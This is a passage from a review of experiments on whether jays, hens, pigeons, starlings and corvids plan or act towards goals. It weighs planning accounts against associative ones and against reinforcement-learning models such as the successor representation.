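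The law of effect does not easily explain this. Rats struggle to learn when food comes a minute after a lever press, and these jays found the spoiled worms hours or days after hiding them. Clayton and colleagues repeated the spoiled-worm condition with a two-day delay on every trial, and after two trials the jays were again hiding far fewer worms than peanuts.

However, a jay that finds a disgusting worm may remember hiding it, and the unpleasant taste may then make the jay less likely to hide worms, as if it had only just hidden that one. Psychologists call this the mnemonic-associative account. On the planning account, the jay instead remembers the spoiled worms when it is about to hide more food, and chooses peanuts because it expects worms to spoil again. Clayton and colleagues accepted that their results could not distinguish between the two accounts.

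### Whether to hide, where, and for how long

Jays do not always learn from losing food they have hidden. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) reported that scrub jays that could not choose where to hide food kept hiding it even though they never got any back. When the jays could choose between two places and got back only the food hidden in one, they quickly learned to use that one. They also learned quickly when they got food back from only one of two successive hiding sessions.

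This fits the earlier result, in which jays that lost their worms hid peanuts instead. The urge to hide something seems to persist despite repeated failure, while the outcome influences what a jay hides and where.

In another of these experiments, the experimenters moved the hidden food to a place the jays had not used, and the jays later hid food in the new place. To test whether they were seeking the new place or avoiding the old one, de Kort and colleagues added a third place where the jays had never found food. The jays avoided the place their food had been taken from and used the other two equally. A weakened memory of hiding food there would be enough to explain this, but a jay that expected theft only in that place would also have no reason to prefer either of the others.

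How long jays must wait to recover food seems to have little effect on how much they hide. Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, let eight jays hide mealworms in three trays, which the birds got back after 1, 25 and 49 hours. Mealworms spoil quickly and thieves may take them, so a jay hiding them with recovery in mind should prefer the tray that comes back first. Over the last three of eight trials, the jays hid about as many worms in the 49-hour tray as in the 1-hour tray (t = 0.125, p = 0.904). In a second experiment with a single tray, they hid an average of 5.24 waxworms when they got it back after seven minutes and 4.97 when they got it back after 26 hours. Either the jays had not learned how long each delay would be, or the delay made no difference to them.

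### A room without breakfast

None of these experiments shows a jay storing food for a future hunger that it does not feel at the time. Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and Clayton tried to show this in 2007 with two experiments. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes both in detail. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* adds that the cages had three rooms and that the jays had powdered pine nuts in the evening and no food overnight.

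1. Over six days, each jay spent some mornings in the room at one end of its cage and some in the room at the other end. One room always had food for the first two hours of the day, and the other never did.
2. Food was freely available for the rest of each day, but only as powder, so the jay could not hide any.
3. On the sixth evening, the jay unexpectedly got food that it could hide and had access to both rooms.

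The eight jays hid an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review (t = 3.01, p = 0.02). The birds varied a good deal, and these figures are compatible with a true difference of about 2 to 19 items.

In the second experiment, the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other. On the test evening, they had both foods to hide. They put more of the peanuts in the kibble room and more of the kibble in the peanut room.

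The mnemonic-associative account cannot explain these results. The jays hid food only once and had not yet recovered any, so no outcome could have strengthened the memory of an earlier act of hiding. A 2025 review, *Episodic memory in animals?*, describes the jays as hiding food every night, which would make that explanation possible. But Amodio and colleagues describe a single opportunity to hide food, as does *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making* by Seed, Clayton and colleagues, two of whom were among the original experimenters.

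Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds* reports that Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, considered these the first tests in any animal to meet the definition of planning. She later proposed one of the main alternative explanations.

### Hiding a food they had gone off

In another 2007 experiment, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton made jays' appetites when hiding food differ from their appetites when recovering it. The jays ate their fill of either peanuts or kibble, then had a chance to hide both. Before recovering their food, they ate their fill of the other one. A jay that was full of peanuts while hiding would therefore be full of kibble at recovery, so it should hide peanuts even though it had just lost its appetite for them.

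Thom and Clayton report that on the first trial the jays hid less of the food they had eaten their fill of, but on the second and third trials they switched to hiding the food they would want when they recovered it. If this was planning, it goes beyond goal-directed action, because the jays would have been acting on a value the food did not yet have.

According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis disputed the result, arguing that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. Correia and colleagues compared separate groups of birds, and two groups can differ in what they hide without either preferring to store the food it will later want. The objection is therefore serious for a claim about what individual jays anticipate.

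Lucy Cheke, who worked with Clayton, saw a different weakness. She thought the scrub jays might simply have worked out which food was worth storing, according to the news report *Clever Eurasian jays plan for the future* (2011). She and Clayton tested four Eurasian jays with peanuts, raisins and two differently coloured boxes. The jays would be full of one food when they got the first box back and full of the other when they got the second, so neither food was the right one for both boxes. Cheke and Clayton reported that the jays hid food to suit each occasion, even when they had little appetite for that food at the time. Cheke cautioned that "we don't know what they know, we only know what they're doing".

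The jays could still have learned a separate rule for each box. Amodio and colleagues point out that both experiments gave the birds several rounds of hiding and recovery. A jay that came back full of kibble and found peanuts would have enjoyed them, and remembering how it had hidden them could have made it more likely to hide them the same way again. The jays' poor performance on the first trial of Correia's experiment fits either explanation, because a planning jay would also have needed one round to find out what it would be eating before recovery.

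### Spreading food around

Shettleworth offers another explanation for Raby's results: jays tend to hide a food away from places where they have already found it. Amodio and colleagues call this compensatory caching. Jays could do this without anticipating the next day's breakfast, and it could be useful in the wild because a thief raiding one place would not get all of one kind of food. Amodio and colleagues mention American crows that carried walnuts up to two kilometres from the trees before hiding them and were never seen hiding any near the trees.

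Brea and colleagues use a slightly different rule in their computer model of food-hiding birds. Whenever a simulated bird is hungry for a food, it becomes a little more inclined to hide that food in the places then available to it. In the room without breakfast, the bird is hungry every morning, so its tendency to hide food there grows. In the second experiment, a bird that has been eating peanuts in the peanut room should still want kibble there, and so hide more kibble in that room. The bird responds to hunger it has already felt in a place, without anticipating future hunger.

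The model also learns when a simulated bird recovers food. If the food is good, the memory of hiding it strengthens the tendency to hide it there again. If the food is bad or missing, the memory weakens that tendency. This learning rule implements the mnemonic-associative account. When Brea and colleagues stopped the tendency to hide from changing with experience, the model did worse only on the 11 planning experiments, so some kind of learning is needed to explain them. Their planning model did no better than the two simple rules.

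A tendency to spread food around does not explain why jays stopped hiding worms that kept spoiling, and learning at recovery does not explain Raby's results. Together, these two simple processes explain all the published findings, but planning would need only one process to do so.

### Nine mornings in three compartments

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensation would lead to opposite choices. On nine consecutive mornings, each Eurasian jay had access to one of three compartments for 15 minutes, in a fixed rotation. The food alternated daily between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts. Because the compartments repeated every three days and the foods every two, each compartment had one food twice and the other once, and the food that had been there less often was due there next. The table shows the predictions for a jay that started with peanuts.

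| Compartment | Days | Food found there | Food due next time | A planning jay hides | A compensating jay hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4, 7 | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |
| Second | 2, 5, 8 | Macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts |
| Third | 3, 6, 9 | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |

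About three hours after the ninth visit, each jay got whole peanuts and halved macadamias. All three compartments were open, and each held a tray of sand. A jay that planned only for the next day would hide peanuts in the first compartment and nothing elsewhere.

Six jays reached the test. One hid nothing, and another hid a single item. Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of where the birds hid food. The model in which each bird had its own favourite food and ignored the compartment had a probability of 0.997. The best planning model had a probability of 0.0014, and compensation had 0.00001. Planning's probability was even that high only because one jay, Lisbon, hid all seven of its items where planning predicted.

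Because two foods might have been too many for the jays to keep track of, the experimenters preregistered and ran a second version in which compartments contained either food or an empty bowl. Three of the six jays spread their food almost evenly, including one that hid nine, eight and eight items in the three compartments. Two others fitted the compensation pattern, though one hid only two items, and the sixth, Lisbon, partly fitted it. An even spread received a probability of 0.72, compensation 0.16 and planning 0.002.

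These results are not strong evidence against either explanation of Raby's findings. Her rooms differed completely and stayed the same for six days, and her jays spent two hours in them at a time. In the new test, the only difference between the compartments was two visits against one, and to plan, a jay had to work out a pattern that repeated every six days. The Eurasian jays also lived as a group and could watch one another in the compartments. Each bird took only one test in each experiment. Amodio and colleagues conclude that their design lets them rule out only very large effects of planning or compensation.

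### The Canada jays

Canada jays hide food throughout the autumn and depend on it to survive the northern winter, so foresight should be as useful to them as to any jay. Yet in Martin's doctoral thesis, *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, they failed to plan for short periods without food. When Martin and others tested Canada jays with Raby's original method, the birds hid their food where there was usually food already, the opposite of what the scrub jays had done. Neither planning nor a tendency to spread food around predicts this. The birds may have preferred a place where they had eaten well.

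The result shows that Raby's finding does not hold for all jays that hide food, but the finding could still be right for scrub jays, and Amodio and colleagues call for someone to repeat the experiment with that species. Replication matters more because other results from the same research programme have proved fragile. Earlier studies had reported that Eurasian jays protect their hidden food according to what another jay can see and wants to eat. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, found little sign of this in five experiments, some of which repeated the earlier work. Clayton is an author of that paper, the compartment study and the computer model, which means that much of the criticism now comes from the group that produced the original findings.

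Recent reviews still disagree about these experiments. *Time in mind* presents Raby's experiment as a demonstration of foresight. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) cites it alongside the failure with Canada jays, but still counts Cheke and Clayton's result as evidence of planning. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports much disagreement about such experiments, but calls the studies of changing appetite clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

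If the results hold, a jay can hide a food it doesn't currently want, so its present appetite does not fully control its behaviour. But a jay could do this because hiding that food had been rewarded before, without anticipating any future need. On this evidence, the hypothesis is wrong about how animals behave, but it may still be right that they cannot foresee future needs.

### Two experiments that could decide it

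Seed and colleagues proposed a change to the breakfast experiment that would remove the advantage of spreading food around. One room would serve kibble in the morning and peanuts in the afternoon, and the other would do the reverse. The jays would get both foods in both rooms, and only the time of day would differ. A jay that hid peanuts in the room with kibble for breakfast would be providing for the next morning. But the birds would have to be equally hungry at both meals. A jay that is hungrier after a night without food might learn more from breakfast than from the afternoon meal, and the hunger rule in the computer model could then produce the same choice.

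Their other proposal would require a jay to combine two things it had learned separately, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did. The jays would first learn that one food rots after they hide it while another ripens. Then, using only peanuts, which do neither, they would learn that one tray comes back early and another late. Finally, they would be given the rotting and ripening foods to hide in these two trays. A planning jay should put the rotting food in the early tray and the ripening food in the late one. Since it would never have hidden either food in these trays before, it would have no remembered act to repeat.

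Success would be hard to explain without some form of foresight, but failure would be much less informative. The jays would first have to learn which tray comes back when, and Thom and Clayton's jays showed no sign of learning this in eight trials.

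## Tests of outcome knowledge in pigeons, hens, starlings and crows

Clayton and Dickinson fed jays powdered peanuts before a search, which changed how much the birds wanted peanuts but not what they knew about the trays. Researchers have done this less often with other birds, but hens have passed a test of this kind. Pigeons have passed an unusual version in which they watched another pigeon to learn what two actions produced. Some well-known experiments on starlings and crows are less direct because they changed the food a bird found, or how it had to get the food, but not its appetite.

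### Hens and two kinds of rice

Björn Forkman, then at the Roslin Institute in Scotland, published a devaluation experiment on ten domestic hens in 2000.

1. On four days, each hen spent 15 minutes in an enclosure with a dish at each end. One dish held green rice flavoured with almond and the other held yellow rice flavoured with banana. Both foods were new to the hens, and each hen always found the same rice at the same end.
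2. On the next day, after four hours without food, the hen ate one kind of rice for half an hour in a cage in a different room.
3. She then had five minutes in the enclosure, where both dishes were now empty and hidden under strips of paper.

Two hens kept escaping and never approached a dish. Seven of the other eight went to the place where they had found the rice they had not just eaten. If the hens had chosen at random, at least seven would have done so about 3.5 per cent of the time. Six hens also pecked at the paper, five of them on the predicted side. At least five would do so by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Both probabilities are one-sided, and a two-sided test would double them.

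Habit is unlikely to explain the hens' choice. In training they had eaten an average of 23.2 grams of the rice they later avoided and 16.8 grams of the other, so a habit of going to the more rewarding dish would not have favoured the one they chose. Forkman concluded that hens have declarative representations, which are stored facts that an animal can use in new circumstances. A procedural representation would instead work like an instruction, such as "go left on entering".

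Like the jays, the hens could have passed because they were drawn to the place they associated with the food they still wanted, without knowing that their approach produced anything. They may also have smelled the almond or banana, since the dishes had held flavoured rice and Forkman doesn't mention washing them. Using clean dishes would remove this problem, and testing more hens would make the result more reliable.

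Hens also learn how much a food is worth to them by eating it in a particular state, as Dickinson and Dawson found with thirsty rats. In *Incentive value learning in domestic hens*, half the hens first ate a new food while hungry and half while full. All were hungry in the test, when a dish they had used earlier contained only shavings. Those that had first eaten the food while hungry spent more time on behaviour such as pecking at the dish (medians of 63 and 37). This does not weaken Forkman's result, because his hens tasted the rice as they filled up on it.

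### Pigeons that learned by watching

Saggerson, George and Honey (2005), in *Imitative learning of stimulus-response and response-outcome associations in pigeons*, tested whether a pigeon can learn what an action produces by watching another pigeon perform it. McGregor, Saggerson and colleagues (2006), in *Blind imitation in pigeons, Columba livia*, describe the procedure.

1. The watching pigeon saw a trained pigeon peck a plate for food lit in one colour, such as red, and step on the same plate for food lit in another, such as green.
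2. The watcher then got free food while a red light was on, and repeatedly saw a green light without any food.
3. In the test, the watcher could peck or step on the plate. Neither light was on and neither action earned food.

The watchers made the movement that had earned the other pigeon the devalued colour of food less often than the other movement. Both movements used the same plate, so in this respect the design is better than Forkman's and resembles the experiments in which rats pushed one pole in two directions. The devaluation was less typical, because the pigeons had learned that one colour came without seed but had not lost their appetite for seed itself.

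Saggerson and colleagues recognised that the result was not conclusive, and McGregor and colleagues explain how it could arise without knowledge of outcomes. The watchers had seen pecking in red light and stepping in green light, so they might have learned to peck in red light and step in green. When the green light then came on without food, any stepping it triggered went unrewarded and weakened, while pecking in the red light was followed by food. This explanation works only if the pigeons did peck and step while the lights were on, and if the effect lasted into a test without lights. Using two grains instead of two colours would avoid the problem. A pigeon could watch another peck for corn and step for wheat, then eat its fill of corn before the test.

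McGregor and colleagues went on to show that pigeons sometimes copy a movement regardless of the outcome. They first rewarded 16 pigeons from the earlier study for both pecking and stepping. Each pigeon then watched another pigeon peck or step for ten minutes without getting any food. In the extinction test, pecks made up 56 per cent of responses in the pigeons that had watched pecking and 26 per cent in those that had watched stepping (p = 0.027).

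The same pigeons later watched birds that earned food either often, about 79 times in 150 responses, or only about three times. They copied the movement equally in both cases, but they responded more overall after watching birds that earned food often, so they had noticed the food. McGregor and colleagues suggest that the sight of another pigeon eating was generally arousing.

These results show that copying does not require knowledge of an outcome, but Saggerson's pigeons may still have had such knowledge. Neither study shows whether pigeons stop performing an action for food when they no longer want that food.

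### A different food for each correct choice

Many studies have tested whether pigeons anticipate a particular food. In a matching task, a pigeon sees a sample, such as a red light, and then chooses between two other stimuli, often after a delay. The sample determines which choice is correct. Urcuioli (2005), in *Behavioral and associative effects of differential outcomes in discrimination learning*, notes that researchers often treated food in such learning only as something that helps to connect a stimulus with a response. On this view, which is close to Thorndike's, it should make no difference whether the two correct choices earn the same food or different but equally good foods.

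In 1970 Trapold found that rats learned faster when each kind of correct choice earned its own outcome, a result called the differential outcomes effect. Pigeons show the effect too. According to *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, they can apparently use the food they expect to guide a choice even after forgetting the sample. The review's best evidence comes from pigeons that learned two matching tasks with the same pair of foods. The table gives an example with invented stimuli.

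| Task | Sample | Correct choice | Food earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Vertical lines | Corn |
| 1 | Green | Horizontal lines | Wheat |
| 2 | Circle | Blue | Corn |
| 2 | Cross | Yellow | Wheat |

The experimenter then swaps the samples, so that the pigeon sees red and must choose between blue and yellow. The pigeon has never made this choice after red, but both red and blue have been paired with corn. Pigeons choose correctly in such tests, and only the shared food can guide them. The logic is the same as in Rescorla's transfer experiment with rats and flavoured water.

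The pigeons may not be anticipating corn, however. Kouwenhoven and Colombo (2016), in *The Differential Outcomes Effect in Pigeons (Columba livia)*, presented a visual distraction during the delay. It impaired performance more in pigeons that earned the same outcome for every correct choice than in pigeons that earned different ones. Kouwenhoven and Colombo think the first group was trying to remember the sample, while the second relied on a feeling the sample had evoked. A sample paired with a better food might excite a pigeon, and the excitement could last through the delay and guide its choice of key. The pigeon would then not need to represent the food itself.

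*Avian Visual Cognition* takes a similar view because experiments had failed to find the effect with outcomes that pigeons like equally. But *A differential-outcome effect in pigeons using spatial hedonically nondifferential outcomes* reports the effect with two outcomes that differed only in which feeder delivered the food. This difference improved the pigeons' accuracy after a delay and allowed them to pass a transfer test with swapped samples. A difference in feeling cannot easily explain these results, although a pigeon that expects food on the left might lean left during the delay and use its posture as a reminder.

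Even if a pigeon expects corn, these experiments, like Rescorla's, don't show whether it chooses a key because it wants corn. One could begin to test this by feeding the pigeon corn until it is full, then letting it choose between a key that had earned corn and one that had earned wheat.

### Pigeons that report what they caused

In 1948 B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food every 15 seconds regardless of what they did. They began repeating odd movements, such as bobbing their heads, as if these brought the food, which Skinner called superstition. If pigeons cannot tell outcomes they caused from outcomes that would have happened anyway, they can hardly act on the contingency between an action and its outcome.

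In 1978 the psychologist Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons can tell if their own peck caused an event. A pigeon pecked a lit centre key. Sometimes a peck turned the key off, and sometimes the key went off regardless of what the pigeon did. Two side keys then lit up. Pecking the right-hand key earned food if the pigeon had turned the centre key off, and pecking the left-hand key earned food if it had not. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) reports that Killeen's pigeons were correct on 80 to 90 per cent of trials. The pigeons also favoured whichever answer earned more food. Killeen concluded that superstitious behaviour comes from this kind of bias and not from an inability to detect causes.

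Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six pigeons and varied the event the birds had to judge. The pigeons did best when the key simply went off, less well when the chamber went dark for three seconds, and little better than chance when they got three seconds of food. A further 60 sessions with food, which began with only the correct key lit, did not significantly raise their accuracy.

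The task probably underestimates how well pigeons know when they have earned food, the outcome that matters most for goal-directed action. They had to answer after eating, and by then they may have forgotten what happened before. Killeen and Smith found in 1984 that accuracy fell as meals got longer. A pigeon also has to turn away from the keys to eat, which would disrupt any strategy such as leaning towards the correct side.

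The test may also overestimate what pigeons know about other events. When the key went off by itself soon after a peck, the pigeons were more likely to wrongly report that they had turned it off. A pigeon could get many answers right by following a rule such as "if I have only just pecked, choose the right-hand key", without comparing what happens with and without a peck. The pigeons also judged something that had already happened, whereas a goal-directed pigeon has to use such information before it acts.

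### Starlings given worse food than they expected

Tolman's rats slowed down after they found sunflower seed in place of bran mash. Psychologists now study such reactions by comparing animals switched from a good food to a poorer one with controls that have always had the poorer one. If the switched animals do worse than the controls, they show successive negative contrast. The law of effect predicts only a gradual decline to the controls' level.

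In successive negative contrast, animals switched from a preferred food to a less preferred one eat less of it than animals given only the less preferred food. Rats and other mammals often show this effect, but earlier experiments had failed to find it in pigeons and chickens. Freidin, Cuello and Kacelnik (2009), in *Successive negative contrast in a bird*, found it in starlings switched from mealworms to turkey crumbs, which they like less. These birds ate fewer crumbs than starlings given only crumbs, and they were more active and probed the feeders more.

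In a further experiment, starlings had four food hoppers, one with mealworms and three with crumbs. A colour marked the mealworm hopper for one group but not for the other. Then all four hoppers held crumbs and showed the colour that had gone with crumbs. Both groups ate similar amounts and became more active to a similar degree, but probing increased less in the group for which colour had marked the mealworms. These birds had apparently stopped looking for mealworms sooner. If disappointment had only made the starlings restless, probing should have risen equally in both groups, as general activity did.

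The difference between starlings and other birds may lie in the methods. Davies, Nicol and Radford (2015), in *Effect of reward downshift on the behaviour and physiology of chickens*, point out that earlier experiments on birds had mostly changed the amount of food and measured only how quickly the bird reached it. They trained 32 hens to walk down a short tunnel to a bowl. Half the hens found ordinary mash, and the other half found mash flavoured with orange oil, which hens like less. On the seventh trial, all the hens got orange mash.

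The hens used to ordinary mash immediately ate much less when given the orange mash, but no less than the controls, so there was no contrast effect. On the next trial they walked to the bowl about as fast as before. Unlike Tolman's rats, they slowed down only over several trials. Davies and colleagues take this gradual change as support for the law of effect, but one bad meal may not have been enough to make the hens expect another. The two mashes looked the same and were equally nutritious, so the change may also have mattered less to the hens than crumbs did to the starlings.

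A starling that eats fewer crumbs than usual after losing its mealworms may remember the mealworms, or may only have a higher standard that makes crumbs taste poor. Freidin and colleagues' experiment was not a devaluation test, because the birds found the poorer food in the hoppers and their liking for mealworms never changed. In a devaluation test, starlings would fill up on mealworms elsewhere, and experimenters would then record which of two empty hoppers they probed.

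### Crows, tools and floating worms

New Caledonian crows make and use stick tools in the wild. In 2002 Weir and colleagues described a captive crow that bent straight wire into a hook to get food out of a device. This looked like foresight, but Rutz and colleagues later found that wild crows routinely bend their stick tools in the same ways (cited in Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues, 2018, *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm*). The captive crow may have been doing what its species normally does with a stick.

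Experiments based on Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher have led to larger claims. In 2009 Bird and Emery gave rooks a clear tube of water with a worm floating out of reach and a pile of stones beside it. All four birds dropped in stones until they could reach the worm. When given one tube of water and one of sawdust, they learned over several trials to use the water. Bird and Emery thought that the rooks might be solving the problem "via causal and analogical reasoning". Other researchers then tested jays and New Caledonian crows, and varied the objects as well as the tubes.

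Ghirlanda and Lind (2017) reanalysed the results of "Aesop's fable" experiments and concluded that they demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding. According to Hennefield and colleagues, Ghirlanda and Lind found that the birds often preferred useful objects from the first trial and improved with practice, which together could explain their success.

Hennefield and colleagues combined five published studies and treated every object drop as a chance to learn, because a single trial could include as many as 17 drops. The table converts the odds from their statistical models into percentages.

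| Choice | Birds | Useful option at the start | Useful option next, after a useful drop | Useful option next, after a useless drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | 22 | 35% | 83% | 40% |
| Sinking or floating object | 18 | 55% | 71% | 61% |
| Solid or hollow object | 11 | 98% | not analysed | not analysed |

The birds' initial preference for water matters most for judging foresight. A bird that understood in advance why stones raise a worm in water should have chosen water at once, but the birds started with no reliable preference. Their odds of choosing water then grew by about 4 per cent with each drop. At that rate, an average bird would need about 16 drops to be as likely to choose water as sand. Hennefield and colleagues argue that seeing the worm come closer rewarded each drop into water. Drops into sand seemed to teach the birds nothing, which is hard to explain if they were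 reasoning about water and volume.

This last inference is weaker than the first. A bird that has learned the rule makes mostly useful drops, so useless drops come mostly from birds that are still learning. Those birds would be less likely to choose water next even if they had learned something from the sand. Hennefield and colleagues also report that the birds transferred nothing from one task to the next. But when the researchers left out the tasks that most birds failed, the estimate suggested some transfer and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). With so few birds, the question remains open.

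The birds' strong preference for solid objects makes their choices hard to interpret. A bird that chooses correctly at once may already have liked heavy objects, perhaps from dropping nuts to crack them, and one that chooses correctly only later may have learned by trial and error. Hennefield and colleagues conclude that experiments of this type cannot separate trial and error from causal reasoning.

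Learning by trial and error also leaves open whether the birds' behaviour is goal-directed, since rats can learn a goal-directed lever press that way. A crow might have learned that stones bring the worm closer, and drop them because it wants the worm. Or the sight of a tube of water might trigger dropping because dropping has been rewarded before. Hennefield and colleagues analysed tasks that varied the tubes and objects but not the bird's appetite.

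A devaluation test could separate these possibilities, provided the crow couldn't see the food. In the usual task the worm floats in full view, so a crow that ignored it after a large meal of worms would show only that it didn't want the worm it saw. A crow could learn to drop a stone into a hole in a closed box for one food and to push a stick into the same hole for another. It would then eat its fill of one food elsewhere and return to the box, which would no longer give food. A crow that acts to get a particular food should favour the action that had earned the food it still wanted.

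A contingency test could use the water tube. A hidden pump would raise the water as often, and by as much, when the bird did nothing as when it dropped a stone. The worm would still rise after each stone, but the stones would no longer make a difference. A second tube, with a different food and no pump, would show whether the bird stopped dropping stones only where they were useless or lost interest in dropping them altogether.

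## What a passed test shows about an internal model

A hen that fills up on green rice and then walks to where she used to find yellow rice must have stored something about the two places. It could be a record of which rice was where, an attraction to each place that changes with her appetite, or a belief that going there will get her yellow rice. Writing a computer model helps to separate these possibilities because the modeller has to specify exactly what the simulated animal stores and how it uses that to choose.

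### A stored value and a calculated one

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) compares two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward. In model-free control, an animal stores a single running estimate of how much reward follows each action. In model-based control, it stores what each action leads to and how good each result is, and it calculates an action's value when it has to choose.

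In an invented example, a rat gets a pellet on half of its lever presses, and a pellet is worth 10 to it. Pulling a chain brings sucrose half the time, and sucrose is worth 8. After long training, both methods value pressing at 5 and pulling at 4, so the rat prefers the lever. An experimenter then takes the lever and chain away and pairs the pellets with illness, which lowers their value to −2. With model-based control, the rat multiplies the chance of a pellet by the pellet's present value:

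before the illness: 0.5 × 10 = 5

after the illness: 0.5 × (−2) = −1

The rat therefore switches to the chain at its first opportunity. With model-free control, the stored value of pressing is still 5. That number contains no record that it came from pellets, so the rat's disgust with pellets cannot change it, and the rat still prefers the lever.

Only more presses can change the stored value. A common rule moves it part of the way towards each new result:

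new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value)

If pressing brings spoiled pellets half the time, the stored value will on average fall from 5 to about 1.1 after ten presses, and below zero after about 18. In extinction, it falls to about 1.7 after ten presses, whether or not the rat still likes pellets. Two groups of model-free rats would therefore slow down at the same rate, so a difference between the groups in extinction is evidence that the rats use information about the food.

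Devaluation changes the value of an outcome. Contingency experiments change how the outcome depends on the animal's actions, for example by making food as likely without a press as with one. Russek and colleagues represent these two kinds of information as separate functions, one for reward and one for the chance that an action in one situation leads to another situation. An animal with model-based control can adjust to either change without further practice, but one with model-free control first has to experience the new results of its own actions.

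Suppose the experimenter doesn't devalue the pellets but also delivers one on half of the occasions when the rat doesn't press. Pressing and waiting are now both worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so a rat that calculates these values has no reason to press. A model-free rat starts with stored values of 5 for pressing and 0 for waiting. After ten waits, its value for waiting has risen to about 3.3, and after more waits it nearly equals the value for pressing. The rat stops favouring the lever without ever storing anything about pellets, so a gradual decline in pressing over several days of free food is weak evidence for an internal model.

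The design with two foods is harder for a model-free rat to pass, because it stores no record of which food each lever earns.

Devaluation changes only the food's value, but a rat can't pass the test unless it knows what the lever produces. The test doesn't show how detailed that knowledge is. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, add a condition from Dickinson and Balleine to the belief and desire criteria: the animal has to represent the outcome while it acts. They treat devaluation as evidence for this condition and for the desire criterion. For the belief criterion, they cite Blodgett's 1929 experiment, in which rats that had explored an empty maze went straight to food on their first run after finding it. They also cite recordings from the hippocampus, where some cells fire when a rat is in a particular place. Before a rat chose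 between two paths, the cells for one path fired in order, followed by the cells for the other.

### A method that adjusts to spoiled food but not to a locked door

An animal could also store, for each situation, how often it expects to reach every other situation afterwards. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed this method, which researchers call the successor representation. The value of being in situation *x* is then:

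V(x) = sum over all situations y of M(x, y) × r(y)

Here M(x, y) is how much the animal expects to visit *y* after *x*, with later visits counting for less, and r(y) is how good *y* is now. As *Reward Bases* explains, an animal that has stored M can recompute all its values as soon as r changes.

The method can give wrong values when M is out of date. In another invented example, a rat has learned from many trips that turning left leads through a middle room to a room with food worth 10, and turning right leads to food worth 4. The experimenter then places the rat further along the left route and lets it discover one change. The table shows the value that three methods then give a left turn. To keep the arithmetic simple, distant visits count as much as near ones.

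| What the rat discovers | Stored value | Successor representation | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 1 × 10 = 10 |
| In the food room, the food is spoiled and worth −2 | 10 | 1 × (−2) = −2 | 1 × 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| In the middle room, the door to the food is locked | 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 0 × 10 = 0 |

A rat using the successor representation turns right as soon as it knows the food is spoiled. After finding the door locked, it no longer expects to reach the food from the middle room, but its stored expectation for a left turn hasn't changed, so it goes left again. If each wasted trip halves that expectation, the value of turning left falls to 5 and then to 2.5, so the rat makes two wasted trips before it turns right.

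Russek and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of two kinds of maze experiment associated with Tolman. In one, a simulated animal wandered at random through a maze. It was then put repeatedly in one place, where it learned there was a reward. On its first run from the start, the successor representation gave it the shortest path. In the other, a barrier appeared on a route the animal had learned, and the animal met it only from the adjacent square. Back at the start, the animal headed for the barrier, whereas a fully model-based animal would have taken the detour. Changing the settings could not make the basic method succeed, because the failure comes from what the method stores.

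Early experiments gave some evidence that animals take such detours, so Russek and colleagues doubt that the basic method is all they use. They describe two improvements. In one, the animal stores single steps and rebuilds its long-range expectations from them at each choice. In the other, it replays past experience between choices until those expectations are up to date. With replay, whether the animal passes might depend on a pause between discovering the barrier and taking the test.

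According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, much behavioural and neural evidence suggests that people and animals use a successor representation, although nobody knows how they acquire it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies the idea to rats and other animals that learn about a place before finding any reward there. This weakens Shea and colleagues' use of Blodgett's rats as evidence that rats know how each step leads to the next, because a rat with only long-range expectations could also have gone straight to the food.

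A rat, monkey or hen could pass the devaluation tests with a successor representation, because only the value of the food changes. Standard contingency tests do not rule this out either, since the animal presses the lever under the new arrangement for days and has time to update its expectations. To separate a successor representation from an internal model, a test has to let the animal learn about the broken link at one point in a sequence and then choose at an earlier point.

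None of the main bird experiments has this form, but one with starlings could. A starling could learn that hopping on one perch leads to a compartment with a drawer of mealworms, and that hopping on another leads to a drawer of less attractive crumbs. The experimenter would then carry the bird into the mealworm compartment, where it would find the drawer locked, and later return it to the perches. If it chose the crumbs on its first hop, it would have combined two steps that it had learned about separately. Control birds would need to find an equally familiar drawer locked somewhere else, to test whether any locked drawer discourages birds from working for mealworms.

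### Planners that fail the test

An animal might fail to respond to devaluation even if it has an internal model. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, propose that practice joins single actions into sequences, which the animal then chooses as a unit without having to think about each step. It judges the sequence by its final result, so it can overlook a change in the value of something it gets along the way.

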